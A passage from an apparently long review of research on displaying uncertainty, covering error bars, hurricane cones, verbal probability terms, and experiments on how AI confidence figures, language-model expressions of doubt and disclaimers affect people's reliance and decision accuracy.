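range for the average trip: 60 ± 1.96 × 10 / √100, or about 58 to 62 minutes

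range for a single trip: 60 ± 1.96 × 10, or about 40 to 80 minutes

A commander who sees a bar from 58 to 62 minutes for the average trip, and allows 62, will be late on about 42% of trips. In 2020, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman found that people make this kind of mistake. Participants who saw ranges for averages overestimated the benefit of an improvement, and would pay more for it, compared with those who saw ranges for individual results.

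People may also misunderstand what the ends of a bar represent. When Savelli and Joslyn displayed a range for the next day's high temperature, some participants thought the two ends were the daytime high and the night-time low, even though a key explained the display. According to Ripberger and colleagues, many people are also unsure how likely different values within a range are. Printing the numbers at both ends may help, since *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, a systematic review, found that people understood ranges better with numerical lower and upper bounds.

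A hypothetical outcome plot replaces the bar with an animation. Each frame shows one possible result, drawn at random according to its probability, such as 55 minutes for the northern road and 63 for the southern. Viewers who know no statistics can watch the frames and judge how often the northern road is faster. In 2015, Hullman, Resnick and Adar compared these animations with error bars and violin plots, which show a distribution as a shape. People compared two or three quantities much more accurately with the animations, but the three displays worked about equally well for most questions about a single quantity.

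The drawback is that viewers may stop watching too soon. If the northern road is faster in 70% of cases, there is about a 15% chance that it will be faster in five or fewer of the first ten frames. Commanders in a hurry might conclude that the roads are equally good, or treat the last frame they saw as the forecast.

### Hurricane cones and tracks

Maps from the US National Hurricane Center show a cone along a storm's predicted path. The cone widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead, but people often think the storm itself will grow. Others assume they are safe outside the cone, although the storm's centre leaves it about a third of the time and damaging winds can extend far from the centre.

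The main alternative is a map with many possible tracks, each from one run of a forecasting model or one random draw from the possible paths. In experiments published in 2017, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr asked people to judge the damage from a hurricane using either a cone or a set of tracks. People with the cone were more likely to misread its width as the size of the storm. Those with the tracks understood the spread of possible paths better, but they gave too much weight to individual lines when judging a particular place. A town directly under a line seemed in more danger than one in the gap beside it, even though another set of random tracks might put a line through the second town. Tracks may therefore be more useful to someone planning for the whole coast than to the mayor of a single town.

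### What "likely" means

Forecasters often use words instead of numbers, and readers vary widely in how they interpret those words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the analysts what probability they had meant. Although they had all agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

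This ambiguity can change a decision. Suppose a convoy commander will turn back if the chance of an attack is above 10%, and receives a report that an attack is "unlikely". The commander will drive on if they take this to mean 5%, but turn back if they take it to mean 25%. Ripberger and colleagues report that people also seem more prone to interpret probabilities in line with their existing beliefs when these are given in words rather than numbers, although they rate much of the research on verbal probabilities as relatively weak.

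A common remedy is to define probability words numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that readers took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought interpretations closer to the official definitions and made the terms easier to tell apart. Some ambiguity remains, because "likely (66–100%)" covers both a 70% chance and near certainty.

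### Applying these findings to AI advice

Many of these misreadings probably carry over to AI systems, because they depend on the display and not on who or what calculated the number. The benefits are less certain to carry over. LeClerc generated the temperatures from the stated probabilities, so he knew the figures were reliable. The figures from AI systems are often overconfident, and operators may not know by how much. Players also learned the true temperature immediately after every decision, whether or not they had salted the road. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a commander who turns back may never learn whether there was an ambush.

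The players also had almost no information except the forecast, whereas operators usually have evidence of their own. The chance of freezing relates directly to the decision about salt, but a classifier's confidence in a label often doesn't relate directly to the decision an operator has to make.

Some evidence suggests that showing uncertainty can help with AI predictions too. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked people to make judgments such as whether a student would pass a course. People made better decisions when they saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. In a second experiment with 600 participants, showing the uncertainty as a needle or as a dot plot made no meaningful difference. But participants learned after every decision whether they had been right,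 much like the players in the road-salting game. The researchers had also checked their uncertainty estimates against the true answers beforehand, and they write that their method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers.

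## Experiments with confidence figures

A confidence figure is about the advice itself, unlike the chance of a freeze in the road-salting game, so experiments with these figures mostly concern behaviour uncertainty. Researchers have tested the figures on members of the public in tasks ranging from guessing incomes to screening for skin cancer. The figures often changed which advice people followed, but improved the accuracy of decisions much less consistently.

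### Better-matched trust without better decisions

Many later studies cite *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). In its first experiment, 72 online workers saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, about each of 40 people from the 1994 US census. They guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their guess and an AI's prediction. Half of the workers also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. After each decision, everyone learned whether they and the AI had been right.

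The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each level of confidence between 50% and 100%. A calibrated AI should be right on about 75% of these cases, and this one was. The workers were right 65% of the time without the AI.

Workers who saw the confidence figures chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. But the figures made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the AI's confidence was high, its predictions rarely differed from the workers' own, so there were few decisions to change. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for the workers too, and their own predictions were still slightly worse than the AI's.

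The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Suppose the figures led each worker to correct one more mistake in 40 decisions, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. With 36 workers in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of at least 1.5 points from chance alone, so the experiment would fail to detect such a gain more often than not.

### Confidence against a track record

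The workers in the income experiment could see how often the AI was right, but the researchers did not vary its record. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied that record in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. They asked 1,224 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After 20 predictions, the workers learned how many they and the AI had got right, and then made 20 more. In the second round, everyone received the same advice, 80% of which was correct.

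Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. These are the effects in the second round:

| What differed between groups | Effect on belief that the advice was right | Effect on switching to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figures (50–80% or 80–100%) | 0.56 | no clear effect |
| Accuracy claimed at the start (60% or 90%) | 0.27 | 0.19 |
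| Accuracy in the first round (55% or 95%) | 0.45 | 0.75 |

High confidence figures made workers believe the advice was more likely to be right, but did not lead them to follow it more often. The AI's record in the first round mattered much more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat a record as a fact and a confidence figure as an estimate.

Relying on a record of 20 cases is risky because an accuracy measured on so few can easily be wrong by nearly 20 percentage points. Workers who had seen the AI do badly in the first round switched to its advice less often in the second, although the advice was as good as everyone else's. They probably got fewer answers right as a result. The workers alone were right about 63% of the time in the second round. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI was right in about 70% of the cases where they disagreed. Rechkemmer and Yin analysed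 trust rather than the accuracy of final decisions, so the loss of correct answers is an inference.

The speed-dating results don't contradict those from the income experiment, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Each worker in the speed-dating experiment saw either only low confidence figures or only high ones, so the results show whether people follow a generally more confident system more often. The income experiment compared confident and unconfident predictions by the same system, which is closer to the distinction an operator needs to make.

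### Percentages and frequencies in skin-cancer screening

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared different ways of showing a confidence figure. They taught 50 people without medical training the warning signs of skin cancer and showed them 15 pictures, 3 of cancers and 12 of harmless moles. Participants judged each picture, saw the AI's answer, and judged again, without receiving any feedback. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 pictures (80%). Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI's help.

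One group saw no confidence figure. A second saw the network's raw percentage, which averaged 88%, and a third saw a calibrated percentage, which averaged 80%. The fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency. For a figure of 72%, the screen showed that among 100 similar pictures, the AI would label 72 benign and 51 of those would actually be benign.

| Display | Switched from a right answer to wrong advice | Switched more often when the AI was more confident |
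|---|---|---|
| No figure | 8 of 18 (44%) | no |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) | no |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) | no |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) | yes |

Only the people who saw frequencies adjusted their reliance to the AI's confidence. The AI's agreement was also less likely to make them more confident in a wrong answer. When their first answer was wrong and matched the AI's, their confidence fell by 2.5 points on average, while it rose by 13 points among people who saw no figure. None of the displays significantly reduced switching to wrong advice, but with about 20 cases per display, only a very large reduction would have been detectable.

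The frequency display may have worked for a reason other than its format. Both of its numbers depend on the AI's confidence, so the count of correct labels falls faster than the confidence does. At 95% confidence, the screen would show about 90 benign pictures out of the original 100, and at 60% it would show 36. The gap between a confident and an unconfident answer therefore looks much larger than it would in percentages. The result comes from only 103 disagreements among about 13 people, so it needs repeating with a simpler frequency display.

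Across all four displays, participants showed no sign of telling good advice from bad. Cao and colleagues report 375 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Based on their totals, participants switched to the AI's answer in 154 of the 289 cases where it was right and in 46 of the 86 where it was wrong, a rate of 53% in both. Accuracy rose only because the AI was right more often than the participants were.

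Accuracy improved because false alarms fell from 321 to 215, but missed cancers, which matter more to patients, rose from 32 to 34. The AI had labelled one of the three cancers benign with a raw confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer before seeing the advice. Calibration lowered the confidence figures by only 8 points on average, so a calibrated display would have given little warning.

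### Labelling the source of uncertainty

Holstein and colleagues tested whether telling people why a system is unsure changes how much they rely on its advice. This experiment comes closer to context uncertainty than the others, because a lack of similar examples is one sign that a case differs from those the system was built on.

In the first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range for each from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimates. The ranges varied from 3% to 90% either side of their midpoints. Half of the participants read that the range was due to "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half read that it was due to "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone had to pass a test on what their term meant.

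The researchers' statistical model implies these weights of advice, where 0 means ignoring the midpoint of the range and 1 means adopting it:

| First estimate | Label | Range of ±10% | Range of ±90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | Aleatoric | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Outside the range | Epistemic | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Inside the range | Aleatoric | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Inside the range | Epistemic | 0.29 | 0.24 |

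People whose first estimate fell outside the advised range gave the advice less weight when the range was wider. This was sensible, because the researchers had designed wider ranges to have less accurate midpoints. People whose first estimate fell inside the range hardly responded to its width.

When a system displays a range, a very uncertain estimate can seem to confirm the operator's first guess, because a wider range is more likely to contain it. Suppose someone guesses that a house costs $150,000. A range of $97,000 to $103,000 excludes that guess, while a range of $10,000 to $190,000 includes it. The wide range is hardly any evidence for the guess, but someone who checks only whether their number falls inside may feel reassured.

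Weights fell more steeply with the epistemic label than with the aleatoric one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues still call the difference a finding in their conclusion, which seems premature.

In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated 16 prices. Everyone saw a range, and half also saw separate ratings of the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The ratings made no significant difference to average reliance, which was 0.45 with them and 0.48 without. People who saw the ratings gave the advice an average weight of 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. They responded about equally to the two kinds of uncertainty.

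When a rating was high, people who saw the separate ratings more often rejected the advice completely than people who saw only the range. This may be the one effect the separate ratings had, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and the result for epistemic uncertainty narrowly missed significance. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether the final estimates were more accurate, so it is unclear whether the extra rejections were good decisions.

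The participants could do little with the distinction. Unlike a commander who can send a scout, they could only raise or lower their estimates, and that choice depends mostly on the total amount of uncertainty. An experiment in which people could pay for more information would be a fairer test of whether the labels are useful.

### Probabilities and the user's own knowledge

Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues found that accuracy improved in their experiment with pictures of plants and animals. The 201 online participants chose from six labels for each picture, first without help and then after seeing the labels ranked by the AI. About half also saw the AI's raw probability for each label, with a coloured bar.

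| | Alone | With ranked labels | With ranked labels and probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The probabilities raised overall accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In separate analyses, the gain was significant for plants (7 points) but not for animals (4 points), although these gains are too similar to show that the effects differed. Participants rated their knowledge of plants at 2.0 out of 6 and of animals at 3.4.

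The probabilities seem to have encouraged people to choose the AI's first label, rather than helping them combine its answers with their own knowledge. If they had helped with that, one might expect a larger gain for animals, which people knew more about. Anyone who always chose the first label would have scored 59%, slightly more than the average participant who saw probabilities. Encouraging that choice still benefits users when the AI is much better than they are, but a designer could get the same benefit more simply by telling them to accept the first label.

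The probabilities also changed how confident people were in their final answers. Without them, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more confident than others, but showing the probabilities nearly removed this difference. This seems to be an improvement, because people who rated their knowledge highly were not consistently more accurate. Average confidence with the probabilities was also within about a percentage point of average accuracy.

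### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set replaces the AI's single answer with a list of possible answers, built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people can use such lists effectively. It also criticizes an earlier test because the experimenters hand-picked pictures to highlight cases where the AI's best answer was wrong or the lists were shorter.

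Experimenters can make lists of AI answers seem more useful than they are by showing only pictures where the AI's best answer is wrong, because any correct choice from the list then counts as a success for the list. Suppose that, across all pictures, the best answer is right for 80% and a list of three contains the right answer for 95%. A person with the list must choose correctly in more than 84% (80 / 95) of the cases where it contains the right answer to do better than someone who always takes the best answer.

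A prediction set is a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to usually contain the right one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the value of these sets for human decisions remains unclear, partly because people can use them in different ways.

The length of the list can make a large difference even when the guarantee is the same. For example, suppose a person who labels 70 of 100 pictures correctly without help keeps their own label if it is on the list, and otherwise chooses at random from the list. The lists contain the true label for 90% of the pictures the person would label correctly alone, and for 90% of those they would get wrong.

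- The rule costs 7 correct answers, because 7 of the 70 right labels are missing from the lists.
- Of the 30 pictures the person gets wrong, the list contains the true label for 27. If each list has two labels, the person's wrong label might be missing from 24 of those lists. A random choice between two labels then gives 12 new correct answers, for a total of 70 − 7 + 12 = 75.
- If each list has six labels, the wrong label might be missing from only 12 of them. A random choice among six gives just 2 new correct answers, and the total falls to 65.

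A person who recognises the right label when they see it would do better than this, but the example shows that lists can include the right label 90% of the time, as guaranteed, and still make decisions worse.

Straitouri and colleagues, whom *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* cites, proposed another approach, in which experts can choose only from the list. They also developed a way to find the error rate that gives the highest expert accuracy. With this approach, an expert who knows the right answer can't give it if the list leaves it out.

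Lists could also help with context uncertainty, but only if their length reflects how unfamiliar a picture is. When a network spreads its probability over many labels, the list gets longer, which may prompt people to look more closely. But the classifier that assigned a 99.999% probability to "truck" for a picture of a fallen tree would produce a list with only that label. A fair test of lists on unfamiliar pictures has to include confident mistakes like this one, because a short list could make people less likely to notice them.

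### Poor calibration as an explanation

One possible reason for the mixed results is that many systems display inaccurate figures. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* provides some evidence for this. In its experiment, 130 people monitored a system that sorted images, and they performed better with a calibrated system than with one that was highly confident whether or not it was right. But figures that are always high don't help people tell good advice from bad, so the improvement may have come from having informative figures at all rather than from their exact calibration.

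Calibration can't explain the other results. Accuracy did not improve in the income experiment, which used well-calibrated figures, but it did in the plant and animal experiment, which used raw probabilities. Cao and colleagues found no clear advantage for calibrated percentages over raw ones, although the two differed by only 8 percentage points on average.

In one experiment, deliberately overconfident advice led to more accurate final decisions than calibrated advice. If users treat "80%" as though it meant 70%, an exaggerated figure may produce the right response. But the exaggeration would stop working once users learned to correct for it, and anyone who took the figures literally would rely on the system too much.

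### Missing or unused knowledge

Another possible reason is that people rarely knew anything useful that the AI didn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to give half of their workers an advantage by withholding the person's marital status, the most important of the eight facts, from the AI, and these workers knew it was missing. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the AI's prediction, and the confidence figures still brought no clear gain in accuracy. But the AI was almost as accurate without the missing fact (83%, compared with 84% on the same general test), so the workers' advantage was very small, and this was a weak test of whether confidence figures help people who know something important.

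The skin-cancer experiment suggests that people need more than the knowledge to spot an AI's mistakes. Most participants recognised two of the three pictures that the AI got wrong, but they abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about half the time. They had no reliable way to tell when they knew better than the AI. A confidence figure describes only the AI's chance of being right, and people also need a reasonable idea of their own chance.

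People's confidence in their own answers affects how much they rely on an AI, regardless of what the screen displays. In Cao and colleagues' data, each additional percentage point of confidence in a first answer reduced the odds of switching by about 4%. *Why not both?* (2023), a study of displays that combine uncertainty with explanations, warns that self-confidence can distort results based on how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. If one group happens to be more self-confident, it may switch less often even if its display is no worse.

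### Format and understanding

Frequencies were the best display in the skin-cancer experiment, but accuracy did not improve in the income experiment, which also used them. Marusich and colleagues compared a needle and a dot plot, which worked about equally well. A better format may make a figure easier to read without helping users decide what to do with it.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, similarly found that familiar analogies made a system's overall accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance or performance. Conversely, people who saw frequencies in the skin-cancer experiment were the only group whose switching followed the AI's confidence, but they did not report understanding the figures better than the other groups.

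### Feedback

Feedback lets people learn how reliable a confidence figure is. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that without feedback, people's reliance on a system depends on whether it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. That can be misleading, because a system that makes the same mistakes as its user will seem reliable.

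Marusich and colleagues found a benefit, which may have been due to the feedback participants received after every decision. Zhang and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, along with 20 practice cases, but found no gain. This suggests that feedback isn't sufficient, though it may still be necessary in some tasks.

People need a lot of feedback to check a confidence figure. Suppose a system displays 80% but is right only 65% of the time at that figure. In 20 such cases, it would be right 13 times on average instead of 16, but there is about a one in eight chance that it would be right 16 times or more. An operator who sees many different figures would need far more than 20 cases to check them all.

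### Less effort when the system is confident

A confidence figure can also change how hard people work before they decide. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. But they also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

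Many of the other experiments would largely miss this effect because participants had to answer before seeing the advice, so they had already looked at the picture or the facts about a person's income. An operator who sees "95%" first may hardly look at the evidence.

Leaving such cases unchecked isn't always a mistake. If the confidence figure is calibrated, checking every one may be too much work when sorting holiday photographs but well worth it when screening for cancer.

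## Experiments with doubt expressed by language models

Language models answer in prose, so developers can have them express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Most experiments with such doubt, like those with confidence figures, concern behaviour uncertainty. One study of warnings about health advice mainly concerned context uncertainty, since it dealt with which kinds of question people should ask a language model at all.

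### When no doubt is expressed

If an answer includes no sign of confidence, readers have to guess how sure the system is, and they seem to guess high. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, by Colombatto and Fleming, reports seven experiments on this. Participants watched people or AI systems make decisions, then rated how confident the decision-maker was in each decision, as Colombatto explains in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. The ratings depended partly on behaviour, such as response times, but participants rated the AI systems as more confident than the people even when both behaved identically. The difference appeared for general knowledge and visual perception, and was smaller for judging emotions. Colombatto and Fleming traced it to people's existing beliefs about what AI can do.

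In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied how accurate readers thought a model's answers were, since someone can think a system is confident and still expect it to be wrong. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

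An AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. The preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions and could decline to answer any of them. According to IBM's news site, IBM Think, the questions concerned small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask a language model declined 3%. In another, the figures were 36% and 6%.

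Across the experiments, people with access to AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it, yet access nearly doubled people's confidence. People also rarely declined when the AI gave advice they hadn't asked for.

The researchers chose questions that the model almost always answered wrongly. This separated the effect of having an AI's answer from the benefit of good advice, but it also means the results can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. They also can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because the model gave hardly any good advice.

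Even the fall in refusals may have been reasonable. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who has usually found chatbots reliable should therefore answer, and should feel more confident.

In three of the experiments, participants earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. They sought or followed the advice less often than when no money was at stake, and their answers were more accurate. In two of the three, they also declined to answer significantly more often, though still far less than people without AI. Some participants may have ignored doubts when mistakes cost nothing. The researchers did not test whether a statement of uncertainty beside the advice would have helped.

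### First-person and impersonal doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw AI answers, half of which were wrong. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers changed them only slightly.

For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

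| What participants saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 75% | 73% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% |

Only the first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with answers that expressed no doubt. The first-person and impersonal groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this does not show that first-person wording works better. In the impersonal group, participants agreed with 71% of the answers that expressed doubt and 85% of those that did not. The difference was smaller in the first-person group (73% and 80%).

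Participants who saw first-person doubt wanted to use the system less, averaging 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4 for impersonal doubt and 3.3 for no doubt. Frequent first-person doubt could therefore drive away users who would have benefited from the system.

People without AI were the most accurate, but this depended on the AI being right only half the time. They correctly answered 78% of the questions that the AI got right and 65% of those it got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers with no expression of doubt correctly answered 88.5% and 33%, respectively. If people behaved the same way with a better system, seeing these answers would improve their accuracy once the system was right more than about 75% of the time.

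### Less reliance or better discrimination

Expressed doubt can reduce reliance on all answers, or it can help people discriminate between right and wrong ones. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues looked at the AI's right and wrong answers separately:

| Group | Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | without doubt | 92% | 56% |
| First-person | with doubt | 89% | 48% |
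| Impersonal | without doubt | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal | with doubt | 83% | 52% |

The researchers had added the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. Acceptance still fell more for wrong answers than for right ones, probably because doubt led people to check and some then found the mistake. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

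First-person doubt may also have made people more careful in general. People who saw it in some answers accepted 56% of the wrong answers that expressed no doubt, compared with 67% for people who never saw any doubt.

Whether random doubt is worth having depends on how often the system is right. The impersonal wording reduced acceptance of right answers by 11.7 percentage points and of wrong answers by 15.2. If a share *p* of the system's answers is right, adding doubt to an answer improves average accuracy only when:

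(1 − *p*) × 15.2 > *p* × 11.7

This holds when *p* is below about 57%. The same calculation for first-person doubt, with reductions of 3.0 and 8.4 points, gives about 74%. If a system is right 90% of the time and people respond as they did here, random doubt would cause more mistakes than it prevents. (These cutoffs are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.)

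A system would do better to express doubt mainly when it is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this could help. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a patterned piece and an AI system picks one from a set the person can't see. The uncertainty was about which piece the person meant.

The 210 participants, all living in the UK, took the role of the person giving instructions. They read what the AI had written after each move and decided whether to accept the move or to intervene, for example by asking for an explanation. Only about 36% of the moves, made by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

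| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, plus doubt when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

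With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The AI often just repeated the instruction, which gave them nothing to check. A precise description of the move helped considerably, even when the AI expressed no doubt. For example, someone who asked for a blue spiral can reject a move if the message describes a green one.

Adding doubt only to wrong moves reduced acceptance of those moves by another 21 points and had little effect on acceptance of right moves. Participants then did about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers had to know the correct piece to decide where to add doubt, and a working system doesn't have that information.

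A working system could use the method in the fourth row, which showed doubt whenever the model's own probabilities were spread over many pieces. About 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, hardly better than the 64% expected from flagging at random. Participants accepted 41% of the wrong moves it flagged, down from 57% with the description alone, but their acceptance of the right moves it flagged also fell, from 87% to 49%.

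Discrimination was significantly worse than with doubt on wrong moves only. It also seemed worse than with no doubt at all, although that difference could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues' participants could look up the answer when they saw doubt, whereas the puzzle participants could only guess or intervene. This may explain why random doubt helped people answer medical questions and almost random doubt did not help in the puzzle. (Poelitz and colleagues write that the doubt in Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't improve accuracy, but the original results show that the first-person wording did.)

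### Errors made without doubt

GPT-4.1's average confidence was almost right, but its confidence in a given move was a poor guide to whether that move was correct. Across all the recorded moves, the model gave its chosen piece an average probability of 55%, and 53% of the choices were correct. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect move, it had given the correct one a higher probability only 65% of the time. On the moves used in the experiment with participants, this fell to 50%, which is no better than chance.

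To find out when the models' uncertainty fails to reflect their errors, Poelitz and colleagues changed the instructions and the available pieces for GPT-4.1 and two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Vaguer instructions increased both errors and uncertainty. Adding pieces that looked like the intended one caused many more errors but only slightly more uncertainty.

Suppose someone asks for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces match. A model with no other information should assign each a probability of about 50%. Instead, the models often moved most of the probability to a single look-alike, and they were nearly as confident in the wrong piece as they had been in the right one. A system that expresses doubt only when its confidence is low would miss many of these errors. The person giving instructions is also unlikely to notice the ambiguity, because they can't see the second piece.

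A system can also ask the user a question when it is unsure. This is more useful than a general expression of doubt if the user has the missing information, since the reply can settle which piece is meant. The models rarely asked. When given images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. With images, GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the original AI player had chosen wrongly (22%) as on turns where it had chosen correctly (11%), but there was no reliable difference when it was given text descriptions instead.

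### Whole answers, steps and single words

A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others, so designers also have to decide where to show uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three possibilities with 192 Americans. Most had university degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each participant answered eight medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could follow links in the model's answers or use a search panel.

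One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a number for each argument for or against the conclusion. The fourth saw uncertain words marked in red.

| Where uncertainty appeared | Agreed with the AI | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
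| Nowhere | 67% | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Single words | 73% | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and none of the displays significantly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The word-level marks significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. This general rise in reliance is the opposite of what designers usually want from an uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassure people. A reader who sees a few red words may assume that someone has checked the rest, but the marks only show the probability the model assigned to the wording. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others found them distracting.

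Participants checked outside sources less often when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such a display as a substitute for checking other sources.

But people may not have needed most of the searches they skipped. The group with the diagram searched for 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. Without an uncertainty display, people searched about equally often in both cases. The reduced checking also had no measurable effect on accuracy, though with 48 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

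People were slightly less confident in their own final answers when they saw uncertainty for the whole answer (4.1 out of 5) or for reasoning steps (4.0) than when they saw none (4.25). This was probably appropriate, since about a third of the final answers were wrong.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of placement because the three displays looked quite different and the word-level figures were calculated differently from the others. The diagram also organised the answer into arguments for and against, which might have reduced checking even without uncertainty figures. The researchers deliberately left the model's overconfidence mostly uncorrected, and better-calibrated figures might have produced different results.

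### Standing disclaimers

Popular chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" with every answer. Because the notice is the same for right and wrong answers, it can't help anyone tell them apart. At best, it makes people more careful in general. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But many participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' own study already checked answers without seeing any uncertainty, because they knew from experience that language models make mistakes.

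*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more detailed warning works better than the standard notice. Of 500 American adults, 384 read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question, and explained what was wrong with it. The other 116 saw only the standard notice. Everyone then read the same five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions.

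People who had read the cards trusted language models less for health information than people who had not (2.7 compared with 3.1 out of 5). Cards about risks specific to health reduced trust more than cards about risks of language models in general. Explaining how the models produce errors made no clear difference. People's confidence about deciding when to use a language model did not differ significantly, averaging 3.9 with the cards and 4.0 without them.

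The effect varied with the kind of question. The cards reduced people's preference for language models over web search when they wanted answers to medical questions or help living with a condition. They made no significant difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred language models with or without the cards. A warning can therefore change the situations in which people would use a system, and so might help with context uncertainty.

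But the experiment only collected ratings of attitudes. Nobody had to accept or reject an answer, so the results can't show whether the cards would help people avoid bad advice. Every group also saw a warning, so the effect of the standard notice is unknown.

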